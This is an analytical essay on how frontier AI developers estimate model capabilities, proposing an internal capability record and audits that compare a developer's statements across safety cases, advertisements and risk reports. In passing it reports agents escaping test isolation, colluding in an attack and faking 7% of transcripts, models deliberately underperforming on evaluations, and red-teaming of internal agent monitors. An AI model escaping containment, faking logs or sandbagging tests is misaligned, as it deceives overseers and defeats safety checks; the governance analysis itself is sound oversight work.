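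The comparison fails because Boeing's engineers chose the limit of 2.5 degrees, so the correct figure existed and someone only had to put it in the assessment. An AI developer, by contrast, has to estimate from tests how good its model is at hacking. The result depends on the tools and the number of attempts the model is given, so two teams can disagree even if both have the latest documents. The 737 MAX also needed a regulator's approval before it could carry passengers, and the ignorance that the inspector general documented was the regulator's. No US agency has to approve frontier models this way, so outsiders are less likely to check an AI developer's outdated estimate.

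### Honest error or motivated judgement

The direction of the mistakes is one clue to their cause. Zhu considers two explanations from sociology for unannounced changes. One is structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody in a specialised organisation sees all the deviations together, so some go unrecorded, but this gives no reason for unflattering ones to be left out more often. The other is decoupling, in which an organisation's public rules come to differ from what it does. Decoupling would make weakened commitments harder to notice than strengthened ones, as they were in Zhu's data. Zhu still declines to infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about what they have added.

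The direction of errors is weaker evidence of self-interest in capability tests, because bad elicitation usually makes a model look weaker and even disinterested evaluators will tend to err on the low side. Comparing how hard a company tries when it wants a high score and when it doesn't would reveal more. If staff allowed a model many attempts on an advertised benchmark but only one on a similar test that could trigger safeguards, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's 12 attempts at hacking contests count in its favor, because a high score made a burdensome rating more likely.

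An exemption from a limit is much harder to trust when it appears only after a model has failed than when it is part of the original rule. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and justified this by saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%. Such a narrow pass could be suspicious, or xAI could have trained the model until it passed, which is what such a limit is meant to encourage.

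Knowing who had seen the contrary evidence also helps distinguish poor communication from wishful thinking. By OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled an outage before the July 2026 incident did not know what other staff had noticed, which suggests poor communication more than wishful thinking. The judgement would be different if evaluators had received a product team's much better result and left it out without explanation.

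Karnofsky's belief that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls doesn't prove that its ratings were unaffected by pressure, because people are poor judges of whether pressure has influenced them. A fairer test would be to give the evidence from before February 2026 to qualified assessors who did not know which ratings would have triggered a pause. If they consistently rated the models higher than Anthropic had, pressure probably affected the original ratings, even if everyone involved was sincere.

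## Keeping one internal record of capability

The OpenAI leaders who handled the outage of July 2026 did not know that other staff had already seen agents getting around the test's isolation. A shared record of each model's capabilities could have given those leaders one place to look for evidence that the isolation was failing, though it would not have changed anyone's incentives.

A capability record would be an internal register of what each model can do, the evidence for each estimate, and the documents that rely on that estimate. The complete record is a proposal, though developers already keep many of its parts. It resembles a risk register. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk register as a central, continuously updated document that tracks every identified risk, its level, its owner and the plans for reducing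 it. A capability record would track abilities instead of risks, because the same ability can matter to several risks and also to an advertisement.

Developers' long safety reports are a poor substitute for a single internal record. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the company publishes one only every three to six months. Someone writing an advertisement is unlikely to search a report of that length for the model's success rate on day-long jobs.

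### What an entry contains

Each entry would cover one model on one kind of task under one set of conditions. The table shows an entry for the invented model with a six-hour time horizon.

| Field | Example | Existing practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | March release, with refusals removed | Existing: OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse |
| Kind of task | Software jobs with automatic checks | Existing in system cards |
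| Elicitation | Standard tools, one week of work on prompts | Partly existing: Anthropic tracks gaps in its elicitation |
| Scoring rule | 50% success on one attempt | Existing in some system cards |
| Estimate and range | 6 hours (4.5 to 7.5) | Partly existing: METR gives ranges for time horizons |
| Date of the evidence | 10 March | Existing: Anthropic's risk reports have a coverage date |
| Evidence | Test logs, expert opinions, objections | Existing: OpenAI's Capabilities Reports collect results |
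| Owner | A named evaluator | Partly existing: Microsoft assigns risks to senior executives |
| Expiry date | 10 September, or when the tools change | Partly existing: OpenAI reviews some reports every six months |
| Documents that rely on it | Safety case, advertisement, terms of service, help page | Proposal |

The version field should show whether anyone has tested that exact model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a model derived from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. This avoids a lot of repeated testing, but the entry for such a model should mark its rating as inherited.

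The record needs a separate field for elicitation because evaluators can leave out basic steps. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had run some tests without letting the model reason step by step or without taking the best of several answers. The company thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability, and it began tracking such gaps systematically. A security engineer reading the capability record would see any such gap next to the score.

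The record should give the date of the evidence, because a report can come out long after its last results were collected. Anthropic's current policy allows at most 30 days between the date a risk report covers and the report's publication.

Once an entry expires, nobody would be allowed to cite its estimate in a new document until its owner has checked it, though the estimate might still be right. Six months is a reasonable maximum, and a much shorter one could lead to rushed testing. Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six in 2024, after finishing one round three days late, because it thought rushed tests were worse.

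OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. An internal record shouldn't have this exemption, since staff and customers often keep using the old model after the new one is released.

The list of dependent documents is the main addition. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes one in its published rules. The nearest example in the study by Stelling and colleagues is NVIDIA's repository of potential hazards, which the company maps to its assets. For each document, the list should give the exact condition it needs, such as "under 25% on a 24-hour job", and any bridging assumption. For example, if a safety case about hacking relies on a coding test, the list should include the premise that the model is no better at attacks than at coding jobs of the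 same length.

### Assumptions in safety cases

Safety engineers already have ways to do this. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to diagram safety cases, gives assumptions their own symbol, so a reviewer can quickly find what the conclusion depends on. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, calls for indicators that show whether the claims in a safety case remain true once the vehicles are on the road. For example, if engineers assumed a maximum rate at which a car's sensors would miss pedestrians, they would keep measuring that rate and reopen the case if it rose too high.

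According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI usually depend on one of three arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent the harm anyway, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first is an assumption about capability, and the second usually contains one too, because a monitor that can contain a weak model may fail against a stronger one.

Developers have published very little about such assumptions. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a developer states the assumptions behind its measures against losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50%, for acknowledging that these measures require assumptions, for instance about what a model tends to do,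 but it did not set out the assumptions behind any specific measure. Ten of the twelve developers scored 10% or less.

The result is weaker evidence about what happens inside the companies, because the researchers assessed only published frameworks. They acknowledge that a developer may do more than it publishes and that scoring involves judgment. The criterion also covers only loss of control, so it doesn't measure how well developers state their assumptions about other risks, such as biological weapons.

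OpenAI's rules have since moved closer to requiring such a record. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For models under the EU's AI Act, it also promises to reassess the risks and update its report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined that justification.

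OpenAI does not specify who watches for those conditions. An engineer who improves the software around a model may never have read the justification, so they may not realise that the improvement has invalidated it. A list of dependent documents would help, because the engineer would only have to report the new result.

### From a new result to a revised document

When a new result arrives, the entry's owner checks how the test was run and decides whether to change the estimate. If the estimate changes, software or a staff member compares the new range with the condition listed for each dependent document. If a document's condition no longer holds, its owner must revise the document or record why they haven't. The old entry stays in the record with its dates, so later reviewers can tell what people knew when they made a decision.

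Suppose engineers give the invented model better tools, and its 50% time horizon rises from 6 hours to 12. By the same formula, its chance of completing a 24-hour job in one attempt rises from 20% to 33%.

The company has a safety case for letting the model work on an internal network. A monitor would catch a failed break-in and stop the model from trying again, so only the first attempt matters. The example assumes that a first attempt at an attack as hard as a 24-hour job would succeed less than 25% of the time. A real developer would presumably demand a much lower figure, but the procedure would be the same.

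| Document | What it needs to be true of a 24-hour job | At 20% | At 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | One attempt succeeds less than 25% of the time | True | False |
| Advertisement: "handles day-long jobs" | At least one of 16 checked attempts usually succeeds | True | True |
| Terms of service | The model fails often enough that users must check its work | True | True |
| Help page | About four attempts in five fail | True | False with the new tools |

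The authors must reopen the safety case, but the advertisement and the terms can stay as they are. Whether the help page needs to change depends on who has the new tools. If only employees have them, customers still get the six-hour model, so the page's owner can leave it alone and record why. The record should therefore keep the six-hour entry for the old tools and add a second for the new ones.

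Under this formula, success on a 24-hour job reaches 25% when the time horizon reaches eight hours. The record could trigger a warning to the people who wrote the safety case as soon as an estimate came close to eight hours. The original range of 4.5 to 7.5 hours implies a success rate of 16% to 24%, which is just under the 25% limit at the high end. If the new range is 9 to 16 hours, the success rate is 27% to 40%, so the assumption fails even at the low end.

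Real ranges can be much wider. In this formula, the range for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, would mean a success rate anywhere from 18% to 73%, which is too wide to tell whether the rate is below 25%. A safety case should therefore use the high end of the range, and an advertisement the low end. Two departments would then use different numbers for the same model, but with the same evidence and a stated reason for the difference.

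Work can sometimes continue when a safety case is reopened. The authors could restrict the model's access to the network, withdraw the new tools or show that the monitor would also catch most successful attacks. They could also raise the limit from 25% to 45%, but this would be much harder to defend because they should be able to explain why they originally chose 25% if 45% is safe. Until they have answered, the company should act as if the assumption were false, because otherwise a slow reply would have the same effect as approval.

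Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. That seems reasonable for a public document, but it is too long for an internal security plan. OpenAI announced its new estimate for Astra on 7 August 2026, only a day after reaching it.

One of OpenAI's documents became outdated. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it did "not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability" and that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. The 2025 text was still in force when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level.

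This was an expectation, not a promise, and readers can see that the document dates from 2025. But if a capability record had linked the passage to Astra's entry, its owner would have received a warning on 7 August and could have added a dated note in a few minutes.

METR (2026) gives a good example of keeping old versions. In May, it published two reviews of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the report as received and one that allowed for changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR recommends the original review and explains in both how they differ. A company that kept only the revised version of an assessment would lose the evidence of what the first version had missed.

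### Forecasts for models still in training

A developer that waits for test results before planning safeguards may have a finished model it can't safely use. OpenAI's rules have included forecasts since its first framework in December 2023, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises as a way to "track, evaluate, forecast, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may assess a model partway through training if forecasts suggest it could be dangerous before release. It also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

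A capability record should label forecasts clearly and give them wide ranges, because developers can't yet predict abilities well. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this margin and that its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. It had relied instead on past observations and rough predictions. It thought the danger was small while abilities improved smoothly, but expected it might need numerical predictions later.

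Suppose the company in the example is training a successor and forecasts a time horizon of 24 hours at release, with a range of 10 to 60. The model would then have a 50% chance of completing a 24-hour job in one attempt, with a range of 29% to 71%. Even the low end is above the 25% limit in the safety case, so the company should start on a new safety argument now, although the model hasn't been tested yet. The marketing department should not advertise the forecast.

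When test results for the new model arrive, the company should replace the forecast with the measured estimate but keep the forecast on file. After several models, it could tell whether its forecasts tend to be too low. If they do, it should start preparing safeguards earlier.

### Who could own the record

The evaluator who owns an entry can correct it but probably can't make the legal or marketing department respond to a warning, so the record as a whole needs a senior owner.

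At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is the obvious candidate to keep this record. Its members already review the Capabilities Reports and judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they can ask for deeper tests. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. These documents already form part of a capability record, but employees have to know to ask for the summary.

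The group's independence is limited, however. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without it. Its work also concerns severe harm, so reviewing advertisements and terms of service would be new to it. The research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement could be responsible for individual entries. All of them report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

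Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out its safety policy, which includes approving relevant development and deployment decisions and reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy. Since the officer already compares safety judgments with commercial documents, reviewing advertisements too would be a fairly small step.

However, the officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, which exposes the officer to the pressure for low ratings that Karnofsky described. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them.

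Less is public about Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues gave it 12% for risk governance, compared with 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. Its framework says "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates, but they could not tell whether these bodies advise or supervise. The body that approves its safety cases would be a sensible owner of the record, because it needs to know when an assumption fails.

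Separating record-keeping from release decisions would be better still. An internal auditor could make sure that owners answer warnings on time, and the Safety Advisory Group or the Responsible Scaling Officer could settle disputes about the estimates. Most developers would have to create the auditor role, since seven of the twelve in the study scored zero for internal audit. None of the twelve had a central office coordinating all its AI risk management.

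### Objections to a single record

If every team copies the same six-hour figure from a shared record, a mistake in that figure will affect every document. When teams keep separate estimates, a mistake by the evaluators may affect only the safety case, and a security engineer with a different estimate may notice it.

Ranges and separate entries for different tools reduce this danger, especially if the product team can add its own results. An evaluator who measured six hours would then see that the product team had reached 12. But if every test shares the same fault, the range will be wrong too. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms could mislead both teams. OpenAI's framework recommends either finding a way to overcome the underperformance or using a cautious upper bound, but someone must first suspect the problem. A developer should therefore pay for at least one estimate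 by people who have not seen the official figure.

An official number can also discourage dissent, because an employee who questions it is disagreeing with the company. The best remedy is to include the objection next to the estimate, with the reasons for it and the result that would resolve the disagreement. Similarly, Anthropic sends internal feedback on a risk report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

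METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is another example of a useful objection. It says that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objects that a staff survey about the use of models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. The verdict covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. These details let a reader see what is in dispute, for which models, and how Anthropic might answer.

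Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also makes it easier for an employee to attach an objection to a single claim without rejecting the whole report, because its section on sabotage is organised around numbered claims. This would not protect an employee whose manager resents the objection, though allowing anonymous comments would help a little. Recording an objection also does not oblige anyone to act on it.

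The record could also help an attacker, since it would list a company's most dangerous models and the assumptions its defences depend on. Most employees don't need that much detail. Someone writing an advertisement only needs to know that the model usually completes day-long jobs with retries and checks, so the test logs can stay with the evaluators.

Developers already restrict information in this way. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from the public version of a pilot risk report but showed it to its technical employees, to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR. It asked the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's current policy is to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and minimally redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance.

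With tiered access, any of those 200 people could still leak a report, and keeping everyone else out partly recreates the ignorance that the record is meant to fix. The company can still warn people without showing them the evidence. For example, whoever wrote a security plan could learn that one of its assumptions had failed and whom to ask, without learning how the model broke in. The company should also keep the record away from its own AI agents, because a model with access to the scores that trigger stricter safeguards could use them to choose which tests to fail deliberately.

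Lawyers may have the strongest objection, which is that a court could order a developer to hand over the record in a lawsuit like those that Florida and eight other states have brought against OpenAI. An entry showing that staff doubted a public claim, or ignored a warning about it, would help the other side. Employees who expect this may write less candidly or keep their doubts out of the record.

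The company has to keep test results and discuss them anyway, so much of the evidence would exist even without the record. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a test result by copying in a lawyer. The record could help the company defend itself if it shows that the company corrected mistakes promptly. But a record with a dozen unanswered warnings would be worse than none, and neither tiered access nor careful ranges would keep it out of court. A developer should therefore start with a few important documents, such as its safety cases and security plans, and add others only as fast as their owners can answer the warnings.

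## Auditing a developer's statements against each other

A capability record would help a developer find its own conflicts, but outsiders couldn't tell whether its staff had responded to the warnings. An auditor can look for conflicts without such a record by comparing what the developer has written in different places. Financial auditors already do something similar with annual reports.

### How the audit would work

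The auditor chooses a date and saves a copy of every document in force on that date, including older articles that the developer hasn't withdrawn. Auditors can easily use the wrong version. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) corrects a background dossier that misdated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and relied on an outdated Google DeepMind framework.

The auditor then extracts the capability statements, including implied ones. For example, when OpenAI called its July test environment "highly isolated", it implied that the models were unlikely to get out. Two people should extract the statements separately and compare their lists, because readers will disagree about what a sentence implies.

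The auditor then records each statement in a common form that lists the model version, task, tools, number of attempts, date, and the lowest or highest success rate the statement allows. If the developer hasn't specified one of these, the auditor should write "not stated" instead of guessing.

Comparing every statement with every other would take too long, since 200 statements make 19,900 pairs. If the statements cover 20 abilities, with ten on each, comparing only those about the same ability leaves 900 pairs. The auditor should also compare statements about different abilities when the developer has linked those abilities, as OpenAI did when it used TerminalBench as a proxy for long-range autonomy.

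A language model could screen the 900 pairs, but people would have to check its work. Suppose ten pairs conflict, and the model flags eight of them along with 5% of the other 890. The auditor would get about 45 false alarms and miss two conflicts.

The auditor then applies the consistency test to each pair. If the statements' conditions differ, the auditor writes down the bridging assumption that would make them conflict and looks for evidence for or against it.

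Auditors will need evidence from the developer to check some pairs of statements, and narrow requests work best. In its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage, METR asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected to rely on in its assessment. METR could not publish the answers. An auditor should also ask who had seen a contrary result before the developer issued the statement.

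How serious a conflict is depends on which decisions would change if the less convenient statement were true. The mistake about Leaked Token in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card is minor because no safeguard seems to have depended on it. A conflict is much more serious if evaluators expect a model to be very good at hacking but rely on its being unable to escape their test.

Finally, the developer gets a deadline to correct or explain each conflict, and the auditor checks the response. A developer can make two statements agree by changing the one that was right, so the auditor has to check the new wording against the evidence. The auditor should also find out whether anyone reconsidered the decision based on the false statement.

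### One completed row

The row below, set out vertically, uses the two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that Brinsa compared.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ability | Speeding up Anthropic's AI research |
| Public statement | AI has sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private statement | Best estimate just below 2, but "plausible" that the true figure is above 2 |
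| Models covered | Those of 15 July 2026, in both versions |
| Common form | Public: below 2. Private: probably below 2, possibly above |
| Bridging assumption | None needed |
| Result | No strict conflict, but the public wording omits the uncertainty |
| Evidence to request | The data and range behind the estimate, and who approved the public wording |
| Seriousness | High, because doubling the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's research threshold |
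| Follow-up | Ask for "roughly 2" in the public version, and check the next report |

This pair would pass the basic consistency test, so the auditor needs to record uncertainty lost from one statement to the other as a separate kind of finding. That loss can matter as much as a conflict when an estimate is this close to a threshold.

### What outsiders can do

An outsider with only public documents can complete every step of the audit up to the request for evidence. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and Zhu's study of revised safety frameworks both began this way.

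Old versions of a document are especially useful. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons at first applied to AI that would significantly help attackers, but now applies only to AI that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic reports that its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

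Those current statements are consistent. But a model that may give significant uplift may also have met the old threshold, and an auditor with only the current policy would miss this. The change could still be justified, since the new wording describes a more specific danger. The auditor should point out that the rating depends on the change, so that readers can judge the reasons for it.

Outsiders usually can't see security plans, unpublished estimates or full details of elicitation. They would not have found the row above from the public risk report alone, because half of it came from the private version.

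According to The Decoder, METR said after the Hugging Face incident that independent investigators would need to run every model involved and reproduce its behavior, access complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

METR investigated on site at OpenAI for six days, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, that about 700 had taken part in the attack, and that 7% of the transcripts it examined were faked. An auditor therefore can't assume that a log accurately records what an agent did, and should compare it with records the agent couldn't alter.

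Inside access also creates risks, because secrets can leak through anyone who has it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

### How financial auditors check other information

International Standard on Auditing 720 (ISA 720) sets out the closest established practice. A company's annual report contains audited financial statements and other information, such as the chief executive's letter. The standard requires the auditor to read this other information and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements or with what the auditor learned during the audit.

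Suppose a chief executive writes in a letter that sales rose 20%, but the accounts show a rise of 12%. The auditor discusses the difference with management and does more work if necessary. The letter may be wrong, the accounts may be wrong, or the auditor may have misunderstood the business. Perhaps the 20% leaves out a division that the company sold.

If the letter is wrong, the auditor asks management to correct it and goes to the board if management refuses. If the board won't act either, the auditor can describe the problem in the published audit report or, where the law allows, withdraw.

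Most of this sequence would work for AI developers. Under ISA 720, the auditor doesn't assume in advance which document is wrong. An AI auditor who finds that an advertisement claims stronger capabilities than the system card reports should likewise consider that the advertisement may be right and the evaluators may have elicited the model's capabilities poorly. ISA 720 also limits the auditor's work, because the auditor compares selected figures and gives no assurance that the rest of the annual report is accurate.

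The main difference is that a financial auditor compares the letter with accounts that the same auditor has just examined. AI developers have no equivalent of those audited accounts. A system card contains the developer's own results, so an advertisement that matches it may just repeat an error. An auditor could create a better basis for comparison by independently retesting a few important entries in a capability record.

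Accounting standards bodies also set detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but no comparable body defines a "day-long job" or "long-range autonomy". The AI auditor therefore has to translate the statements into common terms before comparing them, and the developer can dispute the translation.

ISA 720 would also cover too few documents. It applies to the annual report, so it leaves out most advertisements and press releases, and it expressly excludes prospectuses. An auditor who copied that scope would not have read the successive warnings in Anthropic's share filing.

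### Existing reviews of AI developers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. They can use Anthropic's internal tools and see about as much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

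METR published two assessments of Anthropic within three weeks of that announcement, and it did them on different terms:

| METR's work | Evidence | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| Assessment of research speed, 5 November | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

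METR had agreed to do the earlier review before the October announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and expect different terms in future. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

The terms of the November assessment are harder to reconcile with the announcement. METR wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which sounds broader than the set categories in the announcement. METR's staff had started work in August, so an older agreement may have applied. If the announced terms applied, one of the two descriptions is incomplete. In either case, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings.

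The team at Anthropic was also small for its task. According to Bot Mutiny, it did the work of about two and a half full-time employees over the 11 weeks. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's measurements of what they could do.

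Anthropic also uses the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. SecureBio is an obvious choice to review the biological weapons sections of risk reports, where METR has less expertise. But if each reviewer takes one section, perhaps nobody will compare a claim about biology with a claim about research, or either one with an advertisement. One reviewer should read all the sections and compare their claims.

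OpenAI has allowed similar work for shorter periods. METR spent six days on site in August. Separately, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring of its agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. This kind of review directly tests an assumption in a security plan, which is more useful than checking whether two documents describe the monitor the same way.

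The nearest equivalent at Google was a pilot study early in the year for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the month-long assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted further information important to METR's conclusions. Because the pilot covered several developers, it could also help show whether they mean the same thing by similar claims.

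### Proposals for stronger audits

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Checking commitments would involve some comparison of documents, but neither the proposal nor the pledge appears to make that a separate task.

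Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify claims continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Readers could use such levels to judge a report of no conflicts, which is weak evidence of consistency if the auditor saw only public documents and considerably stronger evidence if the auditor could search internal records.

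Samadi proposes a method that uses only public documents. The auditor rates a claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, whose weights add up to 100. Safeguards and remaining risk have the highest weight, 18, so a rating of 2 there earns 9 points. The auditor separately reports how much confidence the evidence deserves, because a carefully written claim may depend on data that nobody outside the developer can inspect.

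This scoring would expose many vague statements, but it assesses each claim separately, so two well-documented claims could both score highly and still contradict each other. It would work best as preparation for comparing pairs of claims, since a claim that scores badly on scope or testing method will be hard to put into the common form.

### What the law covers

No major law on frontier AI clearly requires an auditor to compare everything a developer says about a model, but some laws make particular inconsistencies risky.

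| Law or code | Main provisions | Consistency across documents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework and model reports, and a ban on certain false or misleading statements | Covered indirectly, for statements about catastrophic risk or compliance |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework, incident reports and penalties for false statements | Covered indirectly, through the penalties |
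| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Safety reports on each model to the EU's AI Office | Covered within the reporting process, but not for advertisements |

SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

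These rules apply to statements in any document, so a blog post or a spokesperson's comment could violate them. If a large developer makes two incompatible statements about the same catastrophic risk, at least one is false. The attorney general would still have to show that the false statement was material, and the developer could rely on the exemption.

Many product claims fall outside the rules. The rules could apply to OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy, because OpenAI made it while defending its compliance. Choi's article about a 25-hour coding run was not about catastrophic risk or compliance, but it could still be evidence that another statement was misleading.

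OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework. Falsely claiming to have followed the older Preparedness Framework might therefore not break the law's rule about compliance, but it could break the rule about managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, so an auditor has good reason to read both.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low bar because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it. But the law requires the company to be honest about the plan it chooses, and a consistency audit tests whether it is.

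New York's law resembles California's. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office said the state's attorney general could also sue over false statements. As in California, a contradiction between a developer's statements could help prove such a case but would not be an offence by itself.

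Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety framework will have to compare the framework with system cards and internal records, but may have no reason to open an advertisement or a share filing. Illinois could get much more from the audits by also having auditors read the developer's other public claims, as ISA 720 requires for annual reports.

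Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For each of the most capable models, a developer that signs the code's safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report. It describes the model's capabilities, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and includes available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must update it when that explanation may no longer hold.

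This comes closest to requiring consistency over time, because a new test result can force the developer to revise an old conclusion. The Code doesn't require anyone to compare the report with advertisements or terms of service, but the AI Office could do so itself. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

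### Weaknesses of the audits

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

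METR depends less on the companies for money. It relies on donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. It took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. METR has also criticised Anthropic in public, most recently by finding it "plausible" that the company's July models had crossed the research threshold. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to review it again, which gives METR a reason to be polite, and readers can't see any criticisms it left out.

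Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison leaves out the examiners' legal powers, which prevent a bank from removing them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the risk reports, but it had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A regulator that chose the auditor and guaranteed access would answer the strongest part of Gyges' objection.

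Redaction weakens an audit even if the auditor is independent. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the company's redactions had made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An auditor could publish a verdict on each pair of statements, even when the evidence has to stay private.

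Models also change faster than auditors can report on them. Anthropic's August report covered its models of 15 July, and METR's review of the research section came out 113 days later. Five days after that, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold the review was about. Rechecking only what has changed would help. If a developer revises one of ten statements about an ability, the auditor has to retest only the nine pairs that include it, instead of all 45.

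A developer may respond to audits by saying less, since it can't contradict a figure it never published. After Google DeepMind dropped the figure from a research threshold, an audit of only its current documents would have counted one fewer possible conflict. Auditors should therefore report deletions and vaguer wording as findings. The laws help by requiring some disclosures, but a company can meet many of these requirements with general language.

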